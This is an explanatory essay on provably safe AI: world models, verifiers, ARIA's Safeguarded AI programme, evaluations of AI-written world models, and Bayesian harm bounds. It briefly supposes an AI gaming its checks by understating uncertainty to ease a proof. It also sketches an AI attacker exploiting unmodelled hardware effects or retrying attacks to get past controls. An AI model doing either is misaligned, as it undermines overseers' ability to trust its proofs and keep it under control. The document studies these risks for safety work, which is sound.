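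This argument rebuts the common objection that world models should be rejected merely because they contain assumptions that may be false, since testing and expert judgement rest on such assumptions too. But it does not show that all methods rest on equally doubtful assumptions. Suppose the utility from the earlier example runs its grid battery at full power for four hours, while an engineer stands by to cut the power at 50 °C. The result does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the coolant pump, because the test uses the real pump. It does depend on the pump working the same way next month. A proof in the proportional model, which leaves out the limit on the pump's output, depends both on beliefs about the pump and on the pump working the same way next month.

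Dalrymple and colleagues go further, claiming that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method. This is close to a truism if any belief about the world counts as a world model, but doubtful if a world model has to be a mathematical description that can support a proof. For example, a utility can have good reason to trust a thermal cut-off switch that has worked in thousands of trials, even if nobody has a usable equation for how the cells heat up.

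Writing an assumption down does not guarantee that anyone will challenge it. It helps most when the mistake is in something the model states and an expert has time to read it. In the proportional model, the cooling term 0.1x grows without limit, and an engineer who knows pumps would probably object to it. But the designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, so their model had no line about it for anyone to question. Length is another obstacle, because few people can read a million lines of code as carefully as one equation.

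### Uncertainty that counts towards the guarantee

A world model can allow for more than one prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues say it should include uncertainty about itself, and that the verifier should account for this uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. Goldhaber imagines writing a model of biology from what he remembers of his ninth-grade science classes. He expects any guarantee based on it would be very weak, because so much would be uncertain.

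Ammann wants the modelling language of the Safeguarded AI programme to support both main ways of expressing such uncertainty. A model's author can give each possibility a probability, which is called Bayesian uncertainty, or list the possibilities without saying how likely they are, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight.

For the battery, an author might give the proportional model a probability of 90% and the capped model 10%. Four hours at full power would then have a 10% chance of overheating the cells. If the specification allows at most a one in 1,000 chance, the verifier will reject this plan. Alternatively, the author could say only that θ, which describes how much the pump's limit reduces cooling, lies between 0 and 0.1. The verifier must then check every value in that range, and it will again reject full power because the safety proof fails above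 about 0.067.

In both cases the verifier applies a stricter test because the author admitted to not knowing something. This is an advantage over using a single model, and it answers critics who assume that a guarantee must treat its model as certain. Stating uncertainty also lets a model account for influences from outside the system it describes, which Ammann says a model of one domain must do. For example, an author who allows for incoming coolant at up to 36 °C must require x ≤ 19 instead of x ≤ 30, and the stricter limit covers the heatwave described earlier.

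However, the guarantee includes only the uncertainty that somebody put into the model. The author cannot determine from the utility's records whether the capped model deserves a probability of 10% or 0.01%. The verifier would approve full power at 0.01%, and also if the author gave the range of θ as 0 to 0.05. Goldhaber's model of biology would give a weak guarantee only because he knows how little biology he remembers. The proportional model gives a full-strength guarantee, although its author has never seen a reading above 40 °C.

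Uncertainty in the model is therefore useful when its author can judge how much there is. An AI that has to deliver a proof also has a reason to understate the uncertainty, because a narrower range makes the proof easier. Bayes' rule can correct bad probabilities as new data arrive, and Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, has proposed a bound on harm that builds on this. But readings below 40 °C would not change the probabilities of the two battery models.

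### What a dangerous plan implies about the world

Some critics say that the world is too complex or chaotic for anyone to build a sufficiently accurate model, even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out very reliably, which requires it to predict the effects of its actions. If AI can become that dangerous, they reason, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

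This is a good reply to anyone who believes both that an AI could plan a takeover in detail and that the world is too chaotic for any useful model, because those beliefs are hard to reconcile. But it supports only the conclusion that some accurate predictions are possible. Dalrymple and colleagues need models good enough for a guarantee, which leaves several gaps in the argument.

The largest gap is that an attacker needs only one plan that works and can choose actions whose effects are easy to predict, while a guarantee must also cover effects that are hard to predict. Someone who wants to ruin the battery can switch off the coolant pump and run the cells at full power. The cells then warm by 2 degrees every five minutes and pass 55 °C after 80 minutes. This prediction is the same for every value of θ, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the pump's maximum output. The utility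 does, because its guarantee has to cover an ordinary evening when the pump is running.

Proponents can reply that the verifier can refuse any plan whose effects the model does not predict well, so nobody has to model every plan an AI might think of. This reduces the work considerably but does not remove the asymmetry, because the guarantee must cover every way an approved plan can go wrong, while the saboteur needs only one. A plan to run at full power until midnight, for example, can go wrong because of the pump, the weather or a faulty thermometer.

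An attacker can also look for effects that the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. In some memory chips, for instance, repeatedly reading the same cells can change the bits stored next to them. An attacker who knows this one additional fact can succeed without a better model of the whole computer than its designers have.

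An AI can also be dangerous without reliable plans. Suppose an attack succeeds only 10% of the time, but the attacker can try 50 times without anyone stopping it. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. An AI can also do great harm by accident because it predicted the effects of its actions badly. Neither case shows that the world is predictable enough for a guarantee.

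It is sometimes possible to act reliably without predicting accurately. A person can cross a crowded railway station without knowing where everyone will be in a minute, because they can see people coming and step aside. An AI could likewise carry out a long plan by correcting its course as it goes. Safety engineers can use feedback too, and the power limit described earlier depends on a fresh temperature reading at each step. But feedback protects people only if they can see a mistake and correct it before it does serious harm, whereas an attacker who fails can often try again.

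The remaining gap is interpretability. If a neural network predicts the world well, its weights must in some sense contain a good model, but people may be unable to understand it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest that an interpretable model could instead allow for a set of possible human behaviours, which would make it less precise.

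People could have the network write out its knowledge as a program. They would then have to check whether the program was accurate and complete, and the best source of information on this would be the AI they did not yet trust. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution, asks whether a separate world model might fail in the same places as the AI's own. Goldhaber expects some overlap, since AI developers train their systems on much the same body of human knowledge. He hopes people will find the shared mistakes when they audit the written model.

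The argument supports the claim that the world is predictable along the routes a capable planner would choose, but it does not show that anyone can write a readable model of everything that matters to a specification. Dalrymple did not rely on this argument when he chose applications for his research programme, Safeguarded AI. In his original thesis for the programme, published in 2024, he asks for problems that are "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". Scientists should already broadly understand the phenomenon and be able to measure it, and small differences in the starting conditions should not overwhelm the predictions. These criteria require predictability to be established separately for each application.

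### The rules of chess and the skill of playing it

Dalrymple and colleagues also compare their approach with one without a separate world model, in which researchers could study a neural network's computations, extract its policy in a readable form, and prove directly that the policy is safe. They argue that this may be harder because a policy can be more complex than the world in which it acts. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Likewise, stating the axioms of Euclidean geometry is much easier than writing a program that is good at proving theorems from them.

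Both examples come from worlds that people defined. The rules of chess fully determine which moves are legal, so a short, readable model of the game is also adequate. In the physical world, a policy can be simpler than an adequate model. "Never use more than 70% of maximum power" is a complete policy for the battery, and anyone can understand it, while a full description of the cells, the pump and the weather would be much longer. A model can also be readable because it omits something important, as the proportional model does.

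Interpretability would help people check a policy, but they would still need a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, people can verify only how an AI's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, people could prove that the battery controller never asks for more than 70% power, but they would need a description of how the cells warm and cool to prove that this limit keeps them below 55 °C.

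The comparison with chess is therefore a stronger reason to try explicit models for software and games than for hospitals. Dalrymple and colleagues claim little more than this, and they call it an empirical question whether models or policies are easier to make interpretable in a given domain.

### Designing systems so that people can verify them

Critics of verification sometimes cite the halting problem, a computer science result showing that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Omohundro replies that engineers do not need to verify every possible program and can design their systems so that safety is easy to prove. For example, nobody can say in advance how long a computer will take to solve some logic puzzles, but a programmer can make the program stop searching after ten seconds and switch to a safe default. It is then simple to prove that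 the program responds in time.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe several ways to make verification easier. Engineers can replace a neural network in the proof with a simpler description that covers its behaviour. They can divide a system into parts, prove something about each part, and combine the results. They can also use verification during training to make a network easier to verify, or replace the network with ordinary software that does the same job.

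Omohundro wants engineers to design physical systems this way too, which directly affects whether the world model is adequate. Suppose the utility installs a device that limits the battery to 70% of maximum power. If x is at most 14, the next x is at most 12.6 + 1.4 = 14, so a battery that starts within this range stays there. The pump's limit matters only above x = 15, so the proof holds for every value of θ. Nobody has to find out how the pump behaves at higher temperatures, because the cells never reach them. The design also copes with the heatwave, since with coolant at 36 °C the cells would reach at most 50 °C.

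The utility has given up 30% of the battery's power in return for a proof that depends only on behaviour it has already observed. This is probably the proponents' best practical answer to the problem of adequacy. Engineers change the system until a simple model fits it, instead of finding a model that fits a complicated system.

The proof still assumes that the pump is running, and if the pump stopped, the cells could pass 55 °C within an hour. More importantly, engineers can redesign only what they build. They can put a virus in a secure laboratory or a robot behind a fence, but they cannot make the human immune system or a national economy simpler to model. A company that limits its batteries' power might also lose out to a competitor that runs them at full power. Dalrymple acknowledges this problem in his thesis, and argues that a safe system makes no difference unless people accept it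 as a substitute for less safe ones.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. He planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions in a particular application and let it act only within agreed limits. Developers would adapt existing frontier models, some to help experts write a world model and a specification, and others to search for proofs. A further training process would turn a powerful model into a controller that the gatekeeper could verify.

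In this plan, the world model would be the "root of trust" for the whole system. Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit it, so the modelling language had to be readable. He divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. The machine-learning team was meant to show, at least in simulation, that a verified controller could outperform controllers without a guarantee. The applications would then show that organisations were willing to use such systems, for example to balance an electricity grid.

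Dalrymple also had the larger political aim of persuading the leading AI developers and governments that they could use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He thought cooperation would become rational if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the resulting systems offered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI along the way.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the planned machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a special team to develop abilities he now expected to arrive "by default", and thought he would probably not have selected any team. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to the tools, and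 said it was still convinced of the programme's vision.

ARIA then also changed the programme's applications. According to its programme page, it cancelled a planned call for projects to apply AI to physical systems and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity. It said that AI had advanced faster than it had projected and that it could no longer assume developers would keep high-risk AI out of public hands, so it wanted to work where the need was most urgent. Existing projects on physical systems could continue to their scheduled end. Dalrymple became a technical advisor, and Ammann succeeded him as director.

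In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a further reason for the new direction. She thinks countries are less likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It is building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, hardware designs and models. Of its £59 million budget, £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its call for these projects, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

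ARIA's reasons for the change do not include a failure of world modelling, and Ammann still names energy, transport and medical devices as areas the programme may expand into once the tools are ready. But the programme would have paid a team to train AI to write world models and then tried the results on physical systems. Proofs about software will provide less evidence of whether AI can model a power grid or a patient. Dalrymple forecasts that general-purpose AI will acquire the missing abilities anyway, and the quality of the models that AI writes will show whether he was right.

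The programme still holds that people should audit what a proof takes for granted, because trust, as Ammann puts it, "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that find hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples, and that show readers which decisions need human judgement. For the battery, such a tool might flag that the proof uses the cooling term up to x = 30 while the data stop at x = 14. An engineer could then spend an hour checking that line instead of reading the entire model.

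Explicit assumptions would be much more useful in practice if an AI tool pointed auditors to the important ones, since an auditor who cannot find them can do little with a long model. But the tool would also give AI a role in the one task that a proof checker cannot do. If it leaves out an assumption, the auditor may never look at it, and no proof will reveal the omission. Ammann says that the programme does not need to trust AI blindly, but she lists how much AI can help as an open question, because it depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

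## How faithful AI-written world models are when measured

Researchers can test Dalrymple's forecast that general-purpose AI will learn to write good world models without a special programme. They give an AI a description of a situation or a set of observations, have it write a world model, and compare the model with something they trust more. Most of the evidence comes from games and simulated worlds, whose rules are fully known, so success there may not carry over to a hospital or an economy.

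### Forty-four scenarios and three kinds of check

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, five language models turn plain-language scenarios into partially observable stochastic games. Each game specifies the players, the possible states, each player's actions, the probability of each next state, and what each player can see. The 44 scenarios comprise 10 toy environments that test the scoring method, 9 games with known rules, 11 open-ended situations, and 14 situations where local customs matter. The results cover 410 first-attempt world models.

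The researchers checked the models in three ways. A mechanical audit confirmed that a model runs, that its probabilities sum to one and that its states and actions fit together. A structural comparison measured agreement with a reference. The researchers also used an automated checklist to look for elements the scenario requires and additions it does not support.

In the mechanical audit, 134 of 135 game models passed, as did 104 of 135 models of open-ended situations and 125 of 140 models of cultural situations. So for small games, language models almost always produce something that works as a formal object.

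The structural comparison gave a different picture. The researchers wrote a reference model for each of the nine games and matched the AI's players, states and actions to it, so that different names would not count as errors. They followed both models for three transitions from the starting state and computed two fractions. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that appears in the AI's model. Precision is the share of the AI's structure that appears in the reference. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

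F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

For simplicity, suppose only transitions count. If the reference has 10 transitions and the AI's model has 20, of which 8 match, then coverage is 0.8, precision is 0.4 and F1 is 0.53. An AI cannot get a high score by including everything it can think of, because precision would fall.

Among the 134 sound game models, 28 matched the reference exactly and the mean F1 was 0.366. The mean hides a split, since the 28 exact matches each scored 1 and the other 106 averaged only about 0.20. Each language model attempted each game three times, with these results:

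| Language model | Mean coverage | Mean precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

Newer and more capable language models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.3, the oldest of the five, produced the most exact matches to the reference models. All 27 world models written by Claude Opus 5 passed the mechanical audit, but only one matched its reference. Claude tended to add detail. In one game, the reference has two bid levels and the instructions rule out inventing others, but Claude allowed bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and built a model with 101 states.

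In the open-ended situations, most of the language models made the opposite mistake and left things out. The researchers had no complete reference there, so they compared the models with lists of expected features. Four of the five language models had high precision, between 0.77 and 0.86, but coverage of only 0.21 to 0.38. Omissions are more worrying for a safety proof than the extra bids, because a verifier cannot account for a person or an outcome that the model leaves out.

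### What a low score shows

A model can get a low F1 score without being wrong. One battery model might have separate states for "pump speeding up" and "pump at full output" where another has a single state. If both predict the same temperatures, they support the same conclusions about safety, but a structural comparison would count the difference as an error.

The researchers wrote the candidate models for the toy environments by hand, so a good scoring method should have given them nearly full marks. Six of the ten scored 1.00, but three scored between 0.68 and 0.78 although they passed every other check. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* attributes the difference to finer branching. Scores also depend on the scoring method. A simpler method, which compares the two models' collections of features without aligning their full structure, gave the same game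 outputs average scores from 0.52 for Claude to 0.82 for Qwen. Qwen moved from third place to first, while Claude stayed last.

The scenario may also allow several formalisations, which could explain cases where five language models all depart from the same reference. Scores varied more between games than between language models, from a mean of 0.095 on the hardest game to 0.634 on the easiest. Among the 107 game models that did not match the reference exactly, 99 had a different number of final states. Some of those differences could be harmless, such as splitting "the deal fails" according to who walked away.

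Other mismatches are plainly errors. The scenario excluded Claude's extra bids, which change the strategies available to the players. No one can yet tell how many of the remaining mismatches are also errors, because the researchers had planned for people to label each feature as required, plausible or forbidden but had not yet done so. The automated checklist cannot replace those labels, because all 135 game models passed the checklist, including the one that failed the mechanical audit.

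A high score can also mislead, because the comparison stops after three transitions. Starting from 25 °C at full power, the proportional and capped battery models make identical predictions for the first 14 steps. A three-step comparison would give them a perfect score, even though only one of them predicts that full power is safe.

The researchers also disabled the language models' reasoning for the games, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do. Letting an AI revise its work after failing the mechanical audit would be of limited help, since only one game model failed it. The AI would need feedback about faithfulness, which the audit does not provide.

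For these reasons, 0.366 is not an estimate of how often AI gets a world model right. The study shows that we can tell little about which model an AI has written from the fact that it passed a mechanical audit. In the open-ended situations, for example, Claude included chance events in 10 of its 11 models, while GPT-5.6 Sol included them in 1 of 11. Once the AI's policy is fixed, a model without chance events gives every harm a probability of 0 or 1, whereas a model with them can give the same harm a small probability, and only one of those answers could be close to the true probability.

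Asking the same AI again does not establish whether its world model is correct either. In 15 of the 45 pairings of a language model with a game, all three attempts produced equivalent world models. These matched the reference in only 4 pairings and differed from it in the other 11.

### When the scenario names a country

The 14 cultural scenarios were used to test whether a detail of the description would change the model. Each had one version that named the country and one that didn't. Naming the country lowered the structural F1 by 0.144 for Qwen, 0.061 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.021 for Claude, and raised it by 0.010 for Llama. DeepSeek ran only with the country named, and the researchers estimated its other score from the remaining four. Qwen's models grew from an average of 7.6 states to 12.2. The checklist scores changed by at most 0.019, too little to reveal the difference.

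In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, without evidence. The researchers varied the location further here. With the label "Crowded India", Llama wrote a model of 8 states in which the robot could get from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. With the label "USA (Native American)", it wrote a chain of 16 states for the same complaint. If a specification required an inquiry before any punishment, a verifier might accept a plan in one of these models and reject it in the other.

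This does not yet show bias, because a country can legitimately matter to such a model, for example through its employment law, and no independent annotators have judged whether the changes were justified. The researchers also sampled each version only once, at a setting that makes outputs vary randomly. In the games, repeated requests gave different models even at the setting meant to minimise this variation, so some of the effect may be due to chance. The scenarios do show that a formal model's structure can change a good deal while the model still passes the automated checks.

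### World models written as programs

Other researchers have had more success by stating the rules in full and asking the AI only to turn them into code. A code world model is a program that takes the present state and an action and returns the next state. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, that writes such programs for three simulated worlds. One is a software team whose hurried work builds up "debt", and each step adds a number of bugs equal to a quarter of the debt, rounded down.

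The programs reproduced all 24 test runs exactly, each lasting 20 steps. When the researchers had the language model predict every next state directly, it completed none of the 24 correctly. Errors accumulate with direct prediction. If each prediction is right with probability 0.4, as in tests on the software-team world, the chance of three correct predictions in a row is 0.4³, or about 6%. A correct program doesn't accumulate errors this way, and the programs stayed correct when the researchers made the quantities 10 or 100 times larger than usual.

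However, "verified" in this work's title has a narrow meaning. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it parses, has the required inputs and outputs, and runs on a set of test states without breaking the declared invariants. These are conditions that should always hold, such as that a stock is never negative. They can also ask a second language model to criticise the program. They state that passing these checks does not establish that the program equals the true dynamics. When an even smaller language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, but none got every branch of the rules right.

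The evidence for accuracy therefore comes from a separate comparison with worlds the researchers had programmed themselves. This comparison can be very strict when the real environment is also a program. Schwoebel and colleagues confirmed that their programs matched the original environments bit for bit on two standard test tasks: finding a key to open a door in a small grid, and balancing a pole on a cart.

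These results are compatible with the low scores in the games. The researchers had fixed the variables of each world and written out its rules, which left the AI little to decide. A language model that starts from an ordinary description must choose what the states are, which seems to be the harder part.

Even translation became unreliable as the number of rules grew. In test worlds with 4 interacting rules, the 7-billion-parameter model's programs answered every test question correctly. Accuracy fell to 53% with 8 rules, 25% with 12, and 15% with 16. Larger language models would probably handle more rules. Schwoebel and colleagues suggest writing complicated worlds in separately checked parts, though the connections between the parts would also need to be correct.

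A bad model can also be worse than none. In the software-team world, a planner that relied on the language model's direct predictions earned 0 points, while random actions earned 3.8 and a simple rule of thumb earned 5.0. A planner using the correct program earned 7.5, the same as one with access to the true rules. The score of 0 may be partly due to unreadable replies, which the planner treated as "nothing changes" and the researchers did not separate from wrong predictions.

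### When the AI has to work out the rules

In most applications, nobody can give the AI a complete list of rules. Schwoebel and colleagues tested this case by showing the language model 1,000 transitions that random actions had produced in the software-team world and asking it to infer the program. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 43%. A larger model with 30 billion parameters reproduced about 90% of the transitions it had seen but answered only 33% of the test questions correctly, and a third model scored 43%.

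The researchers conclude that the problem lay in the data, not the language models. When actions are chosen at random, the team's debt rarely grows large enough to show how debt turns into bugs, so several rules fit the data almost equally well. The utility's battery records have the same kind of gap, and a more capable AI working from those records would face it too.

Choosing better observations helped in a further experiment, in which a program had to identify a hidden set of rules from 108 candidates. With random actions, it never identified two of the five hidden sets within the time allowed. When it chose the actions that best separated the remaining candidates, and deliberately let debt build up, it identified all five in an average of 11.2 steps. However, the correct set was always among the candidates, and building up debt was harmless because it happened in a simulation, whereas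 running real cells hot might cause harm.

Schwoebel and colleagues also found that a model can pass a realistic test without learning the rules. They stored 10,000 observed transitions and predicted each next state by looking up the most similar stored case. This lookup method reproduced all eight test runs exactly, because the runs resembled the stored data. On questions designed to reach every branch of the rules, the method was right only 30% of the time. An auditor who tests a model on ordinary operating records could be misled in the same way.

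### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Neural networks can likewise predict well without relying on the mechanism that produces the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems that were not in its training data.

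The researchers then asked whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They trained it a little further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that described the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One depended only on a planet's mass, through the cosine of a cosine. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

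Such a model may instead retain roughly what it needs for its training task. For example, networks that had learned the board game Othello preferred moves that were legal about 90% of the time or more. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between sufficiency for a task and sufficiency for safety. Two situations may lead to the same reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. A model that learned only to predict reward can do so accurately without distinguishing them. Similarly, an accurate list of legal moves in Othello is not enough to work out which pieces are on the edge of the board.

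Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the design of the orbit experiment caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol. The network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors.

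This improved the predictions but still did not produce Newton's law. With the last 100 positions, the network represented the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler would have described it. With only the last two, it represented the gravitational force instead. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because, over a short interval, they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

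The reply shows that a transformer can learn to represent forces, so the original failure is not a general limit. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the law they hoped to find. They also used simplified orbits, and they tested whether forces could be read from the network's internal activity, not whether the network would use them in a new task. Vafa and colleagues had designed their test around new tasks because a network can contain information it does not use.

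Most importantly for safety, the version that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because using 100 positions averages out more noise than using two. Developers who chose between the networks by accuracy on ordinary orbits would have chosen the one that represented forces less well. That would be reasonable if they only wanted to predict where a planet will be next month, but the network could fail for a spacecraft that fires its engine, because the spacecraft's earlier positions lie on a different ellipse. An AI's world model is more often used in cases like the spacecraft's, because it has to predict what happens after the AI acts.

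### When a learned simulator's verdict should count

Developers of robots and self-driving cars already use learned models to judge whether a controller is safe. The model generates video of what would happen if the controller drove, and the developer counts the collisions. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that engineers used to test an unproven controller in a simulator they had checked against physics and measurements, but now the simulator is itself an unproven product of machine learning.

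A learned driving simulator is least reliable for the actions that matter most. It usually learns from recordings of human drivers, who rarely swerve towards oncoming traffic or brake for no reason. A new controller may do either, and the simulator then has little data from which to predict the result. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence that a simulator must reach in order.

| Level | What the developer must show | What the simulator's verdict is worth |
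|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent | Nothing |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different outcomes | Nothing yet, because the outcomes may be wrong |
| L2 | Reactions are valid within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator detects and refuses cases outside them | It is valid within those limits |
| L3 | Failures at and beyond the limits can be traced to the simulator or to the controller | The same, but failures outside the limits are no longer hidden |
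| L4 | Results in the simulator correlate with results in reality, within the limits | It counts as evidence of safety |

They tried out the lower levels on two driving simulators, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), using 400 short scenes with eight kinds of manoeuvre. Vista produced more realistic video by the standard measures of both appearance and motion. But it carried out the commanded manoeuvre only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for guessing. Its average distance from the commanded path was 4.56 metres, compared with 2.35 for Epona. Its average error stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds, compared with 3.2 for Epona.

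A developer who picked the simulator with the better-looking video would therefore have picked the one that followed commands less well. Two simulators are too few to establish that appearance and control generally conflict, but they show that better-looking video does not guarantee better control. Even Epona's result is modest, because a driver's decision can have consequences well after three seconds.

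The proposal was written for video, but its requirements can also apply to written models. At L2, the utility would have to declare which conditions its records cover, and it could not use the proportional model's proof about full power as evidence until someone had tested the cells at higher temperatures.

Such a strict rule would sometimes be too cautious. The programs that Schwoebel and colleagues obtained from complete rules were right at 100 times the usual scale. Engineers also regularly rely on physical laws outside the range of one installation's records, but they have independent evidence for those laws. An equation that an AI fitted to the records doesn't gain such evidence by having the same form as a law.

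Oefinger and colleagues derived the levels from safety standards for conventional simulators and present them as an initial proposal. They have not shown that the levels are sufficient or in the right order. They did not check Vista's or Epona's reactions against measured physical behaviour, so neither simulator has reached L2. They report that there is no general method yet for defining the conditions a simulator has learned and reliably detecting when it leaves them. L3 needs records of real failures, which are scarce, and L4 needs real outcomes to compare with the simulated ones.

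## Whether an ensemble of models can bound the risk

If nobody can tell which of several AI-written world models is right, a verifier could use all of them as an ensemble, weighting each by how well it explains the data. The verifier would then block any action that a sufficiently plausible model predicts to be harmful. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proved theorems based on this idea.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, introduce it with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. If the committee instead adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate of harm, the true probability cannot be higher. Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them by Bayes'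 rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P_τ(D)

A theory τ is a world model that assigns probabilities to observations, and D is the observed data. The prior P(τ) is the theory's weight before the data are taken into account, and the posterior is its weight afterward. P_τ(D) is the probability the theory assigns to the data.

### Averaging and worst-case weighting

Suppose the controller of the grid battery requests full power for as long as tonight's electricity price stays high. The ensemble has three models, which differ in θ, the strength of the pump's limit. In the capped model, the cells pass 55 °C after three hours and forty minutes, and high prices last longer than that on half of such evenings. In the other two models, only a rare fault would overheat the cells.

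| Model | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (θ = 0) | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Intermediate (θ = 0.05) | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Capped (θ = 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to 0.00518, so the average probability of harm is about 0.5%. The highest probability of harm among models with a weight of at least 1% is 50%. If the utility accepts a risk of up to 1%, the averaging rule passes the request and the worst-case rule blocks it.

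Averaging is the better rule if the weights are right, because about one in 190 such requests would then end in harm, which is within the limit. The worst-case rule gives some protection against wrong weights, but a small change in a weight can reverse its decision. If the capped model's weight were 0.9% instead of 1%, the average would fall only slightly, to 0.47%, while the worst case would fall from 50% to 0.1% and the request would pass.

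The weights in this example deserve little trust because the utility's records fit all three models equally well. The decision therefore depends on a 1% figure that no measurement has influenced.

### The bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues prove their first bound under four assumptions:

- the theories form a list, which may be infinite (mathematicians call such a set countable);
- the true theory τ* is on the list and has a prior above zero, P(τ*) > 0;
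- no two theories give the same probabilities to all observations;
- the observations Z₁, Z₂, … are independent draws from the distribution that τ* describes.

Let H = 1 mean that harm occurs, and let x stand for the situation and the proposed action. After t observations, the verifier looks for a cautious theory τ̃, the one that maximises weight times probability of harm:

P(τ | Z₁…Z_t) · P(H = 1 | x, τ, Z₁…Z_t)

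The theorem states that after some finite number of observations N, the true probability of harm is never higher than the cautious theory's:

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, Z₁…Z_t) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, Z₁…Z_t) for all t ≥ N

The proof uses a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob, which implies that the weight of the true theory, τ*, tends to 1 as independent observations accumulate. From some point on, τ* therefore has the largest weight. If w(τ) is the weight of a theory τ and h(τ) is its probability of harm, then τ̃ maximises w(τ)·h(τ), so w(τ̃)·h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ*)·h(τ*). Because τ* has the largest weight, w(τ*)·h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃)·h(τ̃). So w(τ*)·h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ*)·h(τ*), and dividing by w(τ*) gives the bound h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

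For tonight's request the cautious theory is the capped model, because its product, 0.005, is the largest in the table, and the estimate is 50%. But the theorem does not apply to the battery, because each temperature depends on the one before, so the readings are not independent. The three models also give identical probabilities to everything the utility has recorded, so the weight of the true one never rises. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem does not give a value for N, so a verifier cannot use it to tell whether enough data have arrived.

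### The bound for dependent data

The second bound does not assume independence and allows theories that agree on all the data. It still requires a countable list of theories that includes the true theory with a prior above zero. In exchange, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, 1 − δ.

Its central result limits how far misleading data can lower the weight of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, that weight never falls below δ times its prior, however long the data continue. If the true theory starts at 10% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight never drops below 0.5%.

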